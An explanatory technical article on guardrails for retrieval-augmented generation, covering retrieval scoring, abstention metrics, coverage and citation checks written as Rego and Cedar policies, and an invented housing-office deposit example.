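# Policy-as-code guardrails in retrieval-augmented generation: coverage checks, forced citation and refusal rules

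## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where rules can intervene

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. Software searches the collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. Tang, Li and colleagues point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) that a model's own knowledge is limited to its training, so it cannot by itself answer questions about a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, calls answering from retrieved passages an "open-book" setting.

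Nothing forces the model to keep to the retrieved passages. It can misread one or fill a gap with something it learned in training. Operators therefore add explicit rules to the orchestrator, the software that runs the search, calls the model, evaluates the rules and decides what the user sees. These rules may require, for example, that the passages cover the question or that every sentence carry a citation. Writing them in a machine-readable form that engineers can version and test is called "policy as code".

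In an invented example used throughout, a city housing office runs a RAG system over its laws and leaflets. A tenant moving out asks how many days the landlord has to return the deposit, and whether the landlord owes interest on it. The city's deposit law gives landlords 30 days. A separate ordinance requires them to pay interest, but the office's collection doesn't include it. Researchers build such systems for real tenancy law. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) deals with Ontario's, for paralegals, help-desk staff, and tenants and landlords without lawyers, who need both an answer and the section of the act that governs it.

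### From documents to an answer

Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into passages, often called chunks. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for housing law with chunks of up to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each overlapping the next by 120. The overlap matters because splitting text at a fixed length can separate related points. If a law sets a deadline in one paragraph and an exception in the next, the two may land in different chunks, and a search may find only one of them.

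When a question comes in, the search ranks passages by how well they match it. Lexical search compares words. The usual formula, BM25, scores a passage by adding up a contribution from each question word it contains. Rare words count more than common ones, each further repetition adds less, and long passages score somewhat lower. This works well for names and section numbers but badly for paraphrase. For example, the word "deposit" in a question adds nothing to the score of a leaflet that uses only the phrase "money held against damage".

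Search by embeddings, also called dense or semantic search, is meant to compare texts by meaning. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The network does the same to the question, and the software scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A passage can therefore rank highly even if it shares no words with the question (*PILLAR*, 2026).

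Many systems run both searches. Barua and colleagues rescale each set of scores to a common range and add them, with weights of 0.65 for meaning and 0.35 for words. Some systems then use a slower model to reorder the best candidates. This reranker can improve the order but cannot recover a document that the search missed, a limit that Tatar and Şener (2026) stress in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*.

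The orchestrator places the top few passages in the prompt. In *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the prompt contains five passages between an instruction and the question. The instruction is to answer from the context and, if the context is insufficient, to state that the answer cannot be determined. The model may not follow this instruction, but a rule in the orchestrator takes effect whatever the model does.

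Suppose the system retrieves four passages for the tenant. One sets the 30-day deadline, another explains what a landlord may deduct for damage, another caps the deposit at one month's rent, and the last describes how to file a complaint. None mentions interest. The model then drafts two equally fluent sentences, one saying that the landlord has 30 days to return the deposit and the other saying that the landlord does not owe interest.

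### Why a search always returns something

A search by embeddings ordinarily returns passages even when none of them is relevant to the question. *ANN Search* (2026) gives the standard definition: for a question vector q and a whole number k, return the k vectors in the collection that lie closest to q. Some vectors are always the closest, so the tenant's question would retrieve passages even from a collection of cookery books. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) contrast semantic search, which has no signal for a miss, with a web cache, which reports one when it does not hold the requested page.

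Operators can exclude documents that are too far from the query. Elastic's *k-nearest neighbor (kNN) search*, a documentation page for the Elasticsearch search engine, warns that the search "always tries to return k nearest neighbors", including distant ones, and suggests setting a minimum similarity to prevent this. In the page's example, a filter leaves one document, at a distance of 41.4 from the query. This exceeds the limit of 36, so the search returns nothing.

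Lexical search is a partial exception, because it can exclude any document that shares no word with the question. This seldom helps. Nearly every document in a housing office's collection contains the word "landlord", and even "interest" could match a leaflet about inspections "in the interest of safety".

A high score also doesn't show that a passage contains the answer. Similarity helps rank documents, but it does not necessarily indicate whether a document contains the relevant evidence, as Tatar and Şener point out. A passage on the deadline for returning deposits can score high for a question about interest on deposits because both concern deposits. Rescaling can hide information that the raw scores carried. If the software rescales the scores for each question so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, even a poor match can score 1.

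*Hallucination-Free?* includes a case where this went wrong. When asked for notable opinions written by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, the commercial tool Lexis+ AI presented a real case as his. According to the study, the likely cause was that the text of the case repeatedly used the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

When the retrieved passages lack the answer and the model writes one anyway, it makes an unsupported claim, which is a statement that the passages do not back. The claim may still be true, because support depends only on what the passages say. For the same reason, a supported claim can be false if the passages are wrong.

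In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a simple test of support. A set of passages P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would affirm the statement "According to P, s". The wording need not match. If a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album was released, because a reader can do the subtraction. The test deliberately does not cover whether P is correct, so source quality needs separate checks.

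The deposit case yields all four combinations, if the collection also holds an outdated leaflet from the days when landlords had 45 days.

| Claim in the answer | Do the passages back it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit. | Yes, the current law does | Yes |
| The landlord has 45 days to return the deposit. | Yes, the outdated leaflet does | No |
| The landlord owes interest on the deposit. | No | Yes |
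| The landlord does not owe interest on the deposit. | No | No |

The model may have learned from the ordinance during training that the landlord owes interest, or it may have guessed. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such content a "factual hallucination" and says it can improve a summary. It is less welcome in a RAG system, because neither the tenant nor the orchestrator can use the passages to tell it from the opposite claim. A rule that blocks unsupported claims will block both, so it will sometimes remove a true and useful sentence. The same rule will allow the 45-day claim, because the outdated leaflet supports it. The leaflet is a misleading passage, one that is relevant and fluent but supports a wrong answer.

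Papers define these categories differently, which matters when comparing their figures. *Hallucination-Free?* calls an answer "grounded" only if it rests on the governing law, so an accurate report of a case from the wrong jurisdiction counts as "misgrounded", although it would pass the "According to P" test. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, labels each claim by its source and its correctness, a scheme similar to the table above. But in that scheme, an incorrect claim about the supplied material is a misreading of it, which fails the test of support and so counts as unsupported here.

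### Answering or abstaining

A system that lacks the evidence can decline to answer. Abstention here means declining because the evidence is inadequate. Refusal is the wider word, and also takes in a system that declines to discuss a forbidden topic. (Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject, use "abstention" for both.)

If the retrieved passages contain what the question needs, the system can give the right answer or decline, which is a false refusal. If they do not, declining is a right abstention and answering is a false answer. "False" here describes the decision to answer, so a model that correctly tells the tenant that the landlord owes interest has still given a false answer, because none of the passages it retrieved address the question.

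These four outcomes omit the case where the passages suffice but the model still answers incorrectly. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, count this as a fifth category in a multiple-choice test where they sometimes remove the right option. They call a false refusal a "false abstention" and a false answer a "false commitment". The fifth category is worth keeping separate because improving the decision whether to answer will not correct a misreading.

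An accuracy figure means little without the system's answer rate, which is the share of questions it answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) uses two measures that treat declined questions differently. Reliable accuracy is the share of given answers that are correct. Effective reliability is the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones, divided by all questions, including those the system declined. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 30, its answer rate is 70%, its reliable accuracy is about 86% and its effective reliability is 50%. Both measures depend only on correctness, so a lucky guess counts as a success.

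Neither measure shows whether the 30 refusals were justified. To test that, an evaluation needs to include both questions that the passages answer and questions that they don't, and score each group separately. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) explains that a model that always refuses gets a perfect score on the unanswerable questions, while one that never refuses makes no false refusals on the answerable ones.

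The tenant's question fits this scheme only after someone splits it into two questions, one to answer and one to abstain on. If it is treated as a single question, the passages are insufficient, so a flat refusal would count as a correct abstention, and the tenant would not learn the 30-day deadline that the system had found. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a matter of degree and allow for partial abstention, in which a reply answers part of a question and abstains on the rest. The best reply here gives the 30-day deadline, cites the law, and adds that the documents do not settle whether the landlord owes interest.

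### The two gates

The orchestrator can trigger such a reply at two gates, which are points in the pipeline where a rule can stop, redirect or release an answer.

The gate before generation runs between the search and the model call. At this point the orchestrator has the question, the retrieved passages with their scores, and whatever the collection records about them, such as dates and jurisdictions. A coverage check tests whether the passages contain what the question needs. If they fall short, the system can search again, widen the search to other sources or abstain. Abstaining here saves a model call. The gate cannot check the answer, because it does not exist yet. For example, a coverage check may establish that the passages contain a deadline the user asked about, but not that the model will copy it correctly.

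The gate before release applies once the model has written a draft. Rules here can compare each sentence of the draft with the retrieved passages. The claim that the landlord does not owe interest should fail because no passage supports it. *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies gates of this type that use only the task input, the retrieved text and the answer, and that send each answer either to the user or to further review. Checking support alone does not catch omissions, however. A draft that gives the 30 days but leaves out interest contains no unsupported sentence, so it passes unless another rule compares it with the question.

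Barua and colleagues combine both gates. Their system searches, removes duplicate passages and keeps the best. If the evidence is insufficient, it returns a fixed refusal without calling the model. Otherwise the model writes a draft and a validator checks it against the passages. If the draft passes, the system sends it to the user. If it fails, the model writes one more version with the validator's findings in its input. If that version also fails, the system returns the fixed refusal.

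At both gates, the orchestrator has no access to the ordinance that is missing from the collection. It also cannot independently verify what a passage says, so the 45-day figure from the outdated leaflet can pass both gates unless a rule checks the leaflet's date. The text of a draft shows which passage a sentence cites, but not whether the model relied on that passage when writing it.

The gates also differ in which mistakes they can correct. If a coverage check wrongly lets the tenant's question through, the gate before release may still catch the claim about interest. A false refusal before generation is final because there is no draft for a later rule to check. An answer must pass both gates to reach the user, so adding a second gate that can only block removes some false answers but adds some false refusals.

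This description assumes that the system retrieves once and then generates. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) criticise this fixed sequence in *SoK*, a survey of newer designs, because it cannot correct a poor search. In the "agentic" systems they describe, the model decides whether to search again, what to search for and when to stop. The choice between answering and searching further then recurs at every turn, so a coverage check has to run after each search if a rule, rather than the model, is to determine that choice.

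## Writing the rules as code and evaluating them

To let a rule rather than the model decide whether a system answers, someone has to write the rule in a form that software can evaluate. The usual form comes from access control, the part of computer security that governs who may read or change what. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues define one common version for US federal agencies, in which software checks attributes of the person, the object and the operation against a written policy. For example, a hospital might let a nurse open a record only if the nurse works on that patient's ward. A RAG system needs the same type of decision, based on attributes such as how well the passages cover the question and which passage each sentence cites.

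### Separating the decision from its enforcement

In policy as code, a policy engine evaluates rules against structured data and returns a decision, which separate software then acts on. The IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1999), a draft about granting or refusing requests for network resources, calls these two roles the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. In a RAG system, the orchestrator enforces the decisions. The engine cannot block anything by itself, so a rule has no effect if a programmer forgets to query the engine or ignores the result.

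Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine that evaluates rules written in Rego. It accepts any structured data as input and can return structured data, so a decision can include a message or a list of violations as well as a yes or no. A Rego rule has a head and a body, and the head holds if every condition in the body holds. If two rules have the same head, satisfying either body is enough.

If a field is missing or a condition fails, the result in Rego is "undefined" rather than false. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) point out in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* that some enforcing software may treat an undefined result as permission. A single line that sets the default to false prevents this.

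Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is narrower. An application sends the engine an authorization request, and the engine returns "allow" or "deny". The engine denies a request unless a "permit" policy matches it, and a single matching "forbid" policy overrides any number of permits. AWS proved by automated reasoning that the engine has both properties and that policy order doesn't affect the result. An engineer who adds a "forbid" for withdrawn leaflets can therefore be sure that no other policy overrides it.

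Deny-by-default suits a RAG system because it withholds each answer unless a rule allows it. If the model that scores the passages crashes and leaves its field empty, the user gets a refusal rather than an unchecked answer. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that applies the same principle to the policy engine and blocks the action if the engine fails. This reduces availability, since an outage causes false refusals.

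### A policy for the deposit question

The policy below is an invented one for the housing office, in Rego. Before it runs, the orchestrator has split the tenant's question into a part about the deadline and a part about interest. A model has then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the retrieved passages answer each part. (The next section explains how such scores work. The threshold of 0.7 is arbitrary.)

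```rego
package housing.answers

default generate := false
default release := false

# Coverage condition: which parts do the passages answer?
covered contains part.id if {
    some part in input.parts
    part.sufficiency >= 0.7
}

generate if count(covered) > 0

# Refusal message for each part they do not answer
refusal contains message if {
    some part in input.parts
    not part.id in covered
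    message := sprintf("The office's documents do not answer your question about %s.", [part.topic])
}

# Citation condition: every sentence cites a retrieved passage
retrieved contains passage.id if {
    some passage in input.passages
}

release if {
    generate
    count(input.draft) > 0
    every sentence in input.draft {
        sentence.cites in retrieved
    }
}
```

The orchestrator queries `generate` and `refusal` at the gate before generation, and `release` at the gate before release. The tenant's request goes through as follows.

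| Field in the input | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of the "deadline" part | 0.94 | At least 0.7, so "deadline" joins `covered` |
| Sufficiency of the "interest" part | 0.11 | Below 0.7, so the policy produces a refusal message about interest |
| IDs of the retrieved passages | law-4, damage, law-2, complaints | All four join `retrieved` |
| Citation on the first draft sentence (30 days) | law-4 | In `retrieved`, so the sentence passes |
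| Citation on the second draft sentence (no interest owed) | none | Not in `retrieved`, so `release` stays false |

At the gate before generation, one part is in `covered`, so `generate` is true and the orchestrator asks the model only about the deadline. Suppose the model adds an uncited sentence about interest anyway. The gate before release then blocks the whole draft, and the orchestrator can ask for another version, as Barua and colleagues' housing-law system does. If the new draft contains only the deadline and its citation, `release` becomes true. The tenant reads that the landlord has 30 days, then a message that the office's documents do not answer the question about interest.

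The policy needs the line `count(input.draft) > 0` to block empty answers. Without it, the policy would release an empty answer, because a condition on "every" sentence holds when there are no sentences to break it.

The policy is also easy to satisfy with a bad citation. A draft passes if the model attaches "law-4" to the claim that the landlord owes no interest, because the rule tests citation validity, meaning that the passage was retrieved, but not whether the passage supports the sentence. The office could keep out the outdated leaflet by adding a condition on a passage's status, but only if someone records in the collection which documents are still in force.

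Because the policy is a text file, the office can keep it under version control and log which version decided each request. It can also test the policy without running a model. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes the method: a test is a Rego rule whose name begins with `test_`, and the keyword `with` substitutes made-up input for the real thing. This one checks that an uncited sentence stays back:

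```rego
package housing.answers_test

import data.housing.answers

test_uncited_sentence_stays_back if {
    not answers.release with input as {
        "parts": [{"id": "deadline", "topic": "the deadline", "sufficiency": 0.94}],
        "passages": [{"id": "law-4"}],
        "draft": [{"text": "No interest is owed.", "cites": null}],
    }
}
```

A policy that blocked everything would pass this test, so the office also needs a test in which a properly cited draft gets through. The testing tool can report which lines of a policy the tests covered. If it marks the head of a rule as not covered, the body of that rule was never true in any test, which would expose a test file made up only of blocked drafts. A misspelled test name can also go unnoticed, because the command succeeds by default even when it has run no tests, though an option makes it fail instead.

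### Exact rules, scored rules and prompt instructions

The conditions in the deposit policy are not equally reliable, even though they look alike. The citation condition is an exact rule that looks up an ID in a list, so it gives the right result as long as the list is correct.

The coverage condition is a scored rule. The engine compares 0.11 with 0.7 just as exactly, but the 0.11 is a model's estimate. If the model wrongly gives the interest part 0.8, the engine will let it through every time. Writing the threshold in Rego makes the decision repeatable and easy to audit, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

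Operators also write prompt instructions, such as "cite a passage for every sentence". These change what the model is likely to write, but nothing enforces them. A later section covers how often models comply. An operator who says the system "requires" citations may mean either an exact rule or a prompt instruction, but only an exact rule blocks a draft that lacks them.

Guardrail toolkits mix these types. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails. Developers write the permitted paths of a conversation in a language called Colang. The software turns each user message into a vector and finds the stored examples nearest to it. It can then call a language model three times, to name the user's intent, choose the next step and write the reply. The paths are code, but similarity scores and a model determine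 which path a message takes, so in practice this is a scored rule.

With Guardrails AI, developers describe the required output in an XML-based specification. If an output doesn't meet the specification, the software writes a corrective prompt, has the model try again and checks the new output. A check that a citation field exists is exact, while a check for toxic language relies on a classifier.

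In *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, Etikala (2026) runs NeMo Guardrails as a proxy that inspects requests without any change to the agent's code. If all traffic has to pass through the proxy, programmers don't need to remember to query the rules.

"Policy as prompt" is a scored rule rather than a prompt instruction, because a model judges the text and software enforces the verdict. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) use a model to extract rules from an application's design documents and sort them into allowed and disallowed inputs and outputs. A security engineer reviews the result. The rules and some examples then go into the prompt of a separate model, which judges each input or output and returns a verdict with a short reason. Ordinary software then allows the text, blocks it or raises an alert.

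In tests on a human-resources application and a security application, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs each, GPT-4o judged 68% to 73% correctly and Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, judged 32% to 42% correctly. These are old models, and a current one would probably do better. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the errors were false refusals. The method can handle a wider range of rules than coded conditions can. For example, "do not predict how a court would decide" is easy to put in a prompt but very hard to express as a condition on fields.

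### What an engine can block

Mondl and colleagues wrote Cedar policies for AI agents that work with medical records, and note that Cedar "can deny tool calls but not dialog-only behavior". This limit matters for any system whose product is text. On 300 ordinary tasks with the agent's default tools, the policies blocked 91 runs (about 30%), including all 89 that tried to write to a record. Most of the other runs only looked things up, so there was little for the policies to block.

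The 100% figure measures only how much of the written policy the engine enforced. Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, and an agent that can never write to a record is of little use for many of these benign tasks. Mondl and colleagues also warn that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch the protection off.

An answer from a RAG system is dialogue, so a policy that covered only tool calls would miss it. The deposit policy therefore treats releasing an answer as an action, and the orchestrator holds the draft and queries the engine before showing it. This works only if the text cannot reach the user any other way. Many chat systems display words as the model produces them, and such a system would have shown the tenant the claim about interest before the gate could block it.

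The policy engine decides from the fields it receives, so a rule can use only fields that exist in the input. Cedar is also stateless, so each decision depends only on the current request. To enforce a rule like "stop after three searches" in an agentic system, the orchestrator has to count the searches and include the count in the input.

### What gets lost between the written policy and the code

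Someone also has to translate the office's written policy into conditions. If the policy says "answer deposit questions only from laws in force", code that requires a citation but doesn't check that the cited law is in force will run without errors and release the 45-day answer.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy measured losses of this type when a language model does the translating. They had Claude translate 372 access rules from English into Rego, both with a single prompt and with a pipeline. The pipeline breaks each rule into its parts (the decision, who it applies to, the action, the resource, any condition and the purpose), checks these against a list of permitted terms, and then writes the code. It then compiles the code, runs a style checker and feeds errors back to the model for up to three rounds of correction.

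The pipeline produced code that passed all checks for 50.3% of the rules, against 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of that gap comes from rules for which the single prompt produced no usable code. On the 77 rules where both methods produced code, the pipeline's code passed all checks for 91% and the single prompt's for 74%.

The omissions are more worrying because the code looks finished. Some rules let people access only their own records. The single prompt left out this condition in 60% of cases, which would open the records to everyone with the right job title, while the pipeline never left it out. The single prompt also left out conditions on status, such as "pending", in 44% of cases, and the pipeline again left out none. For rules that prohibit something, the single prompt wrote a working prohibition in three of eight cases and the pipeline in seven.

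These percentages are based on very few rules: five with an ownership condition and nine with a status condition. The pipeline's check for omissions is also narrow. It searches the original sentence for phrases like "their own records" and reports an error if the code has no matching condition. It would not detect a missing "during business hours", which Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list as future work, and the housing office would have to add its own check for "in force". "Correct" here means that the code passed its tests, which the pipeline builds from the same breakdown of the rule as the code. If the breakdown drops a condition, both the code and the tests can lack it. A test written by someone who has read only the original policy is better protection.

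Mondl and colleagues also use a model to write policies, and two critics check the results. One is ordinary software that rejects syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The other is a model that compares the code with the original text. Their source was a synthetic policy of 88 rules for medical-record agents, of which earlier researchers had coded 23 by hand. The generated policies covered more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded version did, which is the main argument for automating the work. But because the critic that judges meaning is also a model, both critics can miss an omission.

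Rules can be lost even earlier, when nobody has listed them and a model has to find them. Later checks on the code cannot recover the rules the model missed. In Kholkar and Ahuja's study, the best model found 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified in the human-resources documents and 19% of those in the security documents.

### Carolina Guide and Policy-Governed RAG

*Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a working assistant that answers questions about academic rules at the University of South Carolina. It enforces its policy at three stages. Before any search, a component classifies the question and returns a fixed refusal if the student asks for something forbidden, such as a course recommendation or someone's personal data. During generation, the prompt contains instructions and the model has to fill in a structured output. Afterwards, another component checks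 the draft, corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with serious ones.

If no passage reaches a similarity of 0.15 to the question, the system also declines before generating an answer and refers the student to a human adviser. Every substantive answer needs at least one citation, and software builds the citations from the records of the retrieved documents, so the model cannot invent a source. It can still cite a real source that does not support its claim. Requiring one citation per answer is much weaker than requiring one per sentence, since the rest of the answer can go uncited.

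When the assistant rejects a question as out of scope, it searches for related content it is allowed to discuss and offers rephrased questions. These steps add about 150 milliseconds.

In a test with 30 questions, the assistant refused 12 of the 14 it should have refused and answered 14 of the 15 harmless ones. In one failure, a student asked about the Aiken campus, the search returned rules for the Columbia campus, and no guardrail caught the mismatch.

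Most of this test concerns forbidden topics, so it barely measures whether the assistant abstains when it lacks evidence. The assistant refused the only question with no matching content in the collection, but Torkian and Zhou left that question out of the score because the refusal came from a failed search and not from a guardrail.

They also varied the citation rule on 60 questions. The assistant refused 5% of them with no rule, 6.7% with one required citation and 10% with three or more. Reviewers found unsupported claims in 2 of 20 answers without the rule and in 0 of 20 with one required citation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

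*Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design for regulated fields like finance and pharmaceuticals. It has a control layer that checks outputs against legal and internal policies before release, a cryptographic record of every cited source, and a signed receipt that an auditor can verify later. The receipt could show which version of a passage the system cited and which checks the answer passed, but not whether the passage was true.

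Le Ray's proposal is an untested research design. He sets targets of at least 20% fewer confident errors, responses within 900 milliseconds for 95% of requests, and at most 2.2 times the usual serving cost. He labels these targets unvalidated, and the pilot study that would test them is optional. The proposal usefully describes what an auditable system might record, but it gives no evidence about how many errors the rules would prevent.

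### Testing a rule change before release

Rules change after launch. The housing office might lower its threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 because tenants complain about refusals, or to spend less on extra searches. *RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) treats each change to search, the choice of model or the conditions for abstaining like a software release that has to pass a test before it replaces the current version.

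The operator first fixes a margin δ, the largest loss of quality that is acceptable. The framework then compares the new version with the old on the same questions and computes confidence intervals for the changes in quality (Δq), cost (Δc) and response time (Δl). It promotes the new version only if

lower bound of Δq ≥ −δ, and (upper bound of Δc < 0 or upper bound of Δl < 0),

and if the change also passes a set of hard gates. A security failure or a leak of test questions into the tuning data blocks the release however much money the change would save.

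For example, suppose δ is 0.01 and the lower threshold changes quality by between −0.02 and +0.01. The true loss might exceed the margin, so the verdict is "inconclusive" and the old threshold stays. If a larger test narrows the interval to between −0.008 and −0.002, the change passes on quality even though it makes answers slightly worse, because the office agreed in advance to accept a loss that small.

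In the paper's clearest case, a configuration tested on 249 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several documents, made about two fewer calls per question on average. Quality fell by 0.04, more than the margin allowed, so the framework did not promote it. In another experiment, a selector meant to avoid risky savings passed every validation check but then lost too much quality on three of four held-out sets. An operator who tunes a threshold and tests it on the same questions could easily make the same mistake.

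In a stress test on cases that Krueger and colleagues assembled, the framework's cautious selectors blocked 66% of changes and let through no recorded loss of quality. Choosing by cost, by speed or at random let through losses in 25% of cases. The cases are not a sample of real releases, and the researchers say they have not yet worked out how much is lost when changes are wrongly blocked.

The formula requires a change to reduce cost or time, but a stricter citation rule will usually add work. Taken literally, the formula would reject such a rule even if it improved the answers, so an office that wants fewer unsupported claims would have to declare that as the objective.

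### Whether a perfect guard is possible

Testing can show that a rule makes few mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines when a rule could make none. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns "block" or "pass". A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

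Their main theorem is that, for a model that can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every string, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is decidable, that algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, it can be used to build such an algorithm. Given any string, the algorithm searches through prompts and random seeds until it finds a pair that makes the model produce that string. The search always succeeds because the model can produce every string, and the guard's verdict then determines whether the string is forbidden.

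If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could list the exceptions in a table, and the corrected guard would decide the policy after all.

This result does not apply to exact rules. Looking up a citation in a finite list is decidable, and the deposit policy already does it without error.

Comparing a score with a threshold is also decidable, and the theorem is relevant to the property that the score is a proxy for. The theorem would apply if the office wanted to block every false statement and no true one, because no algorithm can sort even the sentences of arithmetic into true and false. It is less clear whether the theorem applies to support. The test described earlier, whether an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s", does not define a precise set of strings, and Amer and colleagues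 do not show that support is undecidable.

A related result applies to prompt instructions, though they are not guards. For some policies, including the one on arithmetic, no algorithm can list all the permitted outputs. Even a model that obeyed such a policy perfectly would therefore leave out infinitely many permitted outputs.

The paper also clarifies what the orchestrator gains by treating release as an action. A monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions. This applies to the tool calls in Mondl and colleagues' system. But if the violation is delivering a forbidden text, the monitor has to judge the text first, so the original limit applies again. The orchestrator can hold the draft and block the sentence about interest, but some check still has to recognise that the sentence is unsupported.

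These limits are mild for a working system. Real answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and an exact guard exists in principle, though it may be impractical to build. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, so a scored rule could be wrong very rarely in ordinary use. It does rule out a general promise of perfect enforcement. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules about meaning as a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary. For instance, the housing office could require that at most one in a hundred released sentences lacks support, and measure this on a monthly sample of tenants' questions.

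## Coverage checks: judging whether the retrieved passages suffice

A coverage check at the gate before generation would produce the sufficiency scores in the deposit policy. The check that needs the least computation reuses the similarity scores from the search.

### Minimum retrieval scores

Search products other than Elasticsearch also let an operator set a minimum score. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's document search, describes a `score_threshold` between 0 and 1 and warns that a higher value may exclude useful chunks. Cloudflare's *Result filtering* documents a similar setting called `match_threshold`. If no passage reaches the minimum, the orchestrator can abstain, as the University of South Carolina's assistant does.

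An example in OpenAI's guide shows that a minimum similarity score can remove irrelevant passages but still admit ones that don't answer the question. The question is when "we" went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, one naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about a delicious moon cake scores 28%. A minimum of 40% removes the sentence about moon cake. But if the collection lacked the sentence with the date, the one about Armstrong would still pass, and the model would receive a passage about the right event with no date in it.

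Chen and colleagues use a similar example, the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. Two passages together answer it, one naming the director as Bong Joon-ho and the other giving his year of birth, 1969. Suppose the search finds the first passage, but instead of the second it finds one saying that *Parasite* won an award in 2019. Both passages are about the right film, but neither gives the birth year, and a model might even answer 2019. Raising the minimum score would not help, because a missing fact does not lower the scores of the passages that the search did find.

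Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, measured how well the top score predicts a failed search, using 11 search models and 28 datasets. They counted a search as successful if at least one of the first 25 passages was relevant. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful search has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC reached about 0.75 for the best search models on ordinary questions, but stayed between 0.520 and 0.611 for every model on questions that require logical reasoning. This is probably because developers train embedding models to reward closeness in meaning, so a passage can score highly even if it violates a condition in the question.

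The gap between the first score and the 25th works better than the top score alone. When a search succeeds, the right passage tends to stand out from the rest, while a failed search often returns many passages with nearly equal scores. On the reasoning questions, switching to the gap or a similar measure raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 for embedding models. Holdcroft and colleagues also simulated a system that answers only the 10% of reasoning questions with the highest confidence. Its accuracy was 74.1% when it ranked questions by the gap and 65.8% when it ranked them by the top score, compared with 63.5% for answering every question.

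The gap requires no extra computation, so it is a sensible replacement for a minimum score. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) adds other signals that are easy to compute, such as question length, since longer questions tend to require more steps. But all of these signals predict whether the search went well, and Holdcroft and colleagues count a search as successful if it finds even one relevant passage. The two *Parasite* passages would count as a success even though they lack the birth year.

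### What "sufficient" means

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the property that a coverage check should measure. The context, meaning the retrieved passages taken together, is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context. A plausible answer must, among other things, be of the right type, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place.

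A coverage check can use this definition before anyone knows the answer, because the definition doesn't depend on the true answer. The "According to P" test from the first section checks whether the passages support a given sentence. The passages are sufficient if at least one sentence that answers the question would pass that test.

Joren and colleagues add that the passages must allow a definitive answer, which makes the test stricter than the word "plausible" suggests on its own. They count incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information as insufficient, and they also discuss some hard cases.

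Multi-hop questions, such as the *Parasite* question, require facts from several passages. The reader may combine these facts only if the passages also supply the link between them. For example, the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. The context is sufficient if the passages also include the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

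An ambiguous question can still have sufficient context if the passages distinguish its possible meanings and answer the intended one. For example, a user might ask what sport Mia plays when the passages say that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. The system still has to find out which Mia the user meant or give both answers.

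The passages can also be ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if another sentence mentions that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. This inference depends on knowing that no train runs from Texas to France, and the definition does not specify how much of such background knowledge a reader may use. Two careful people could therefore label some cases differently.

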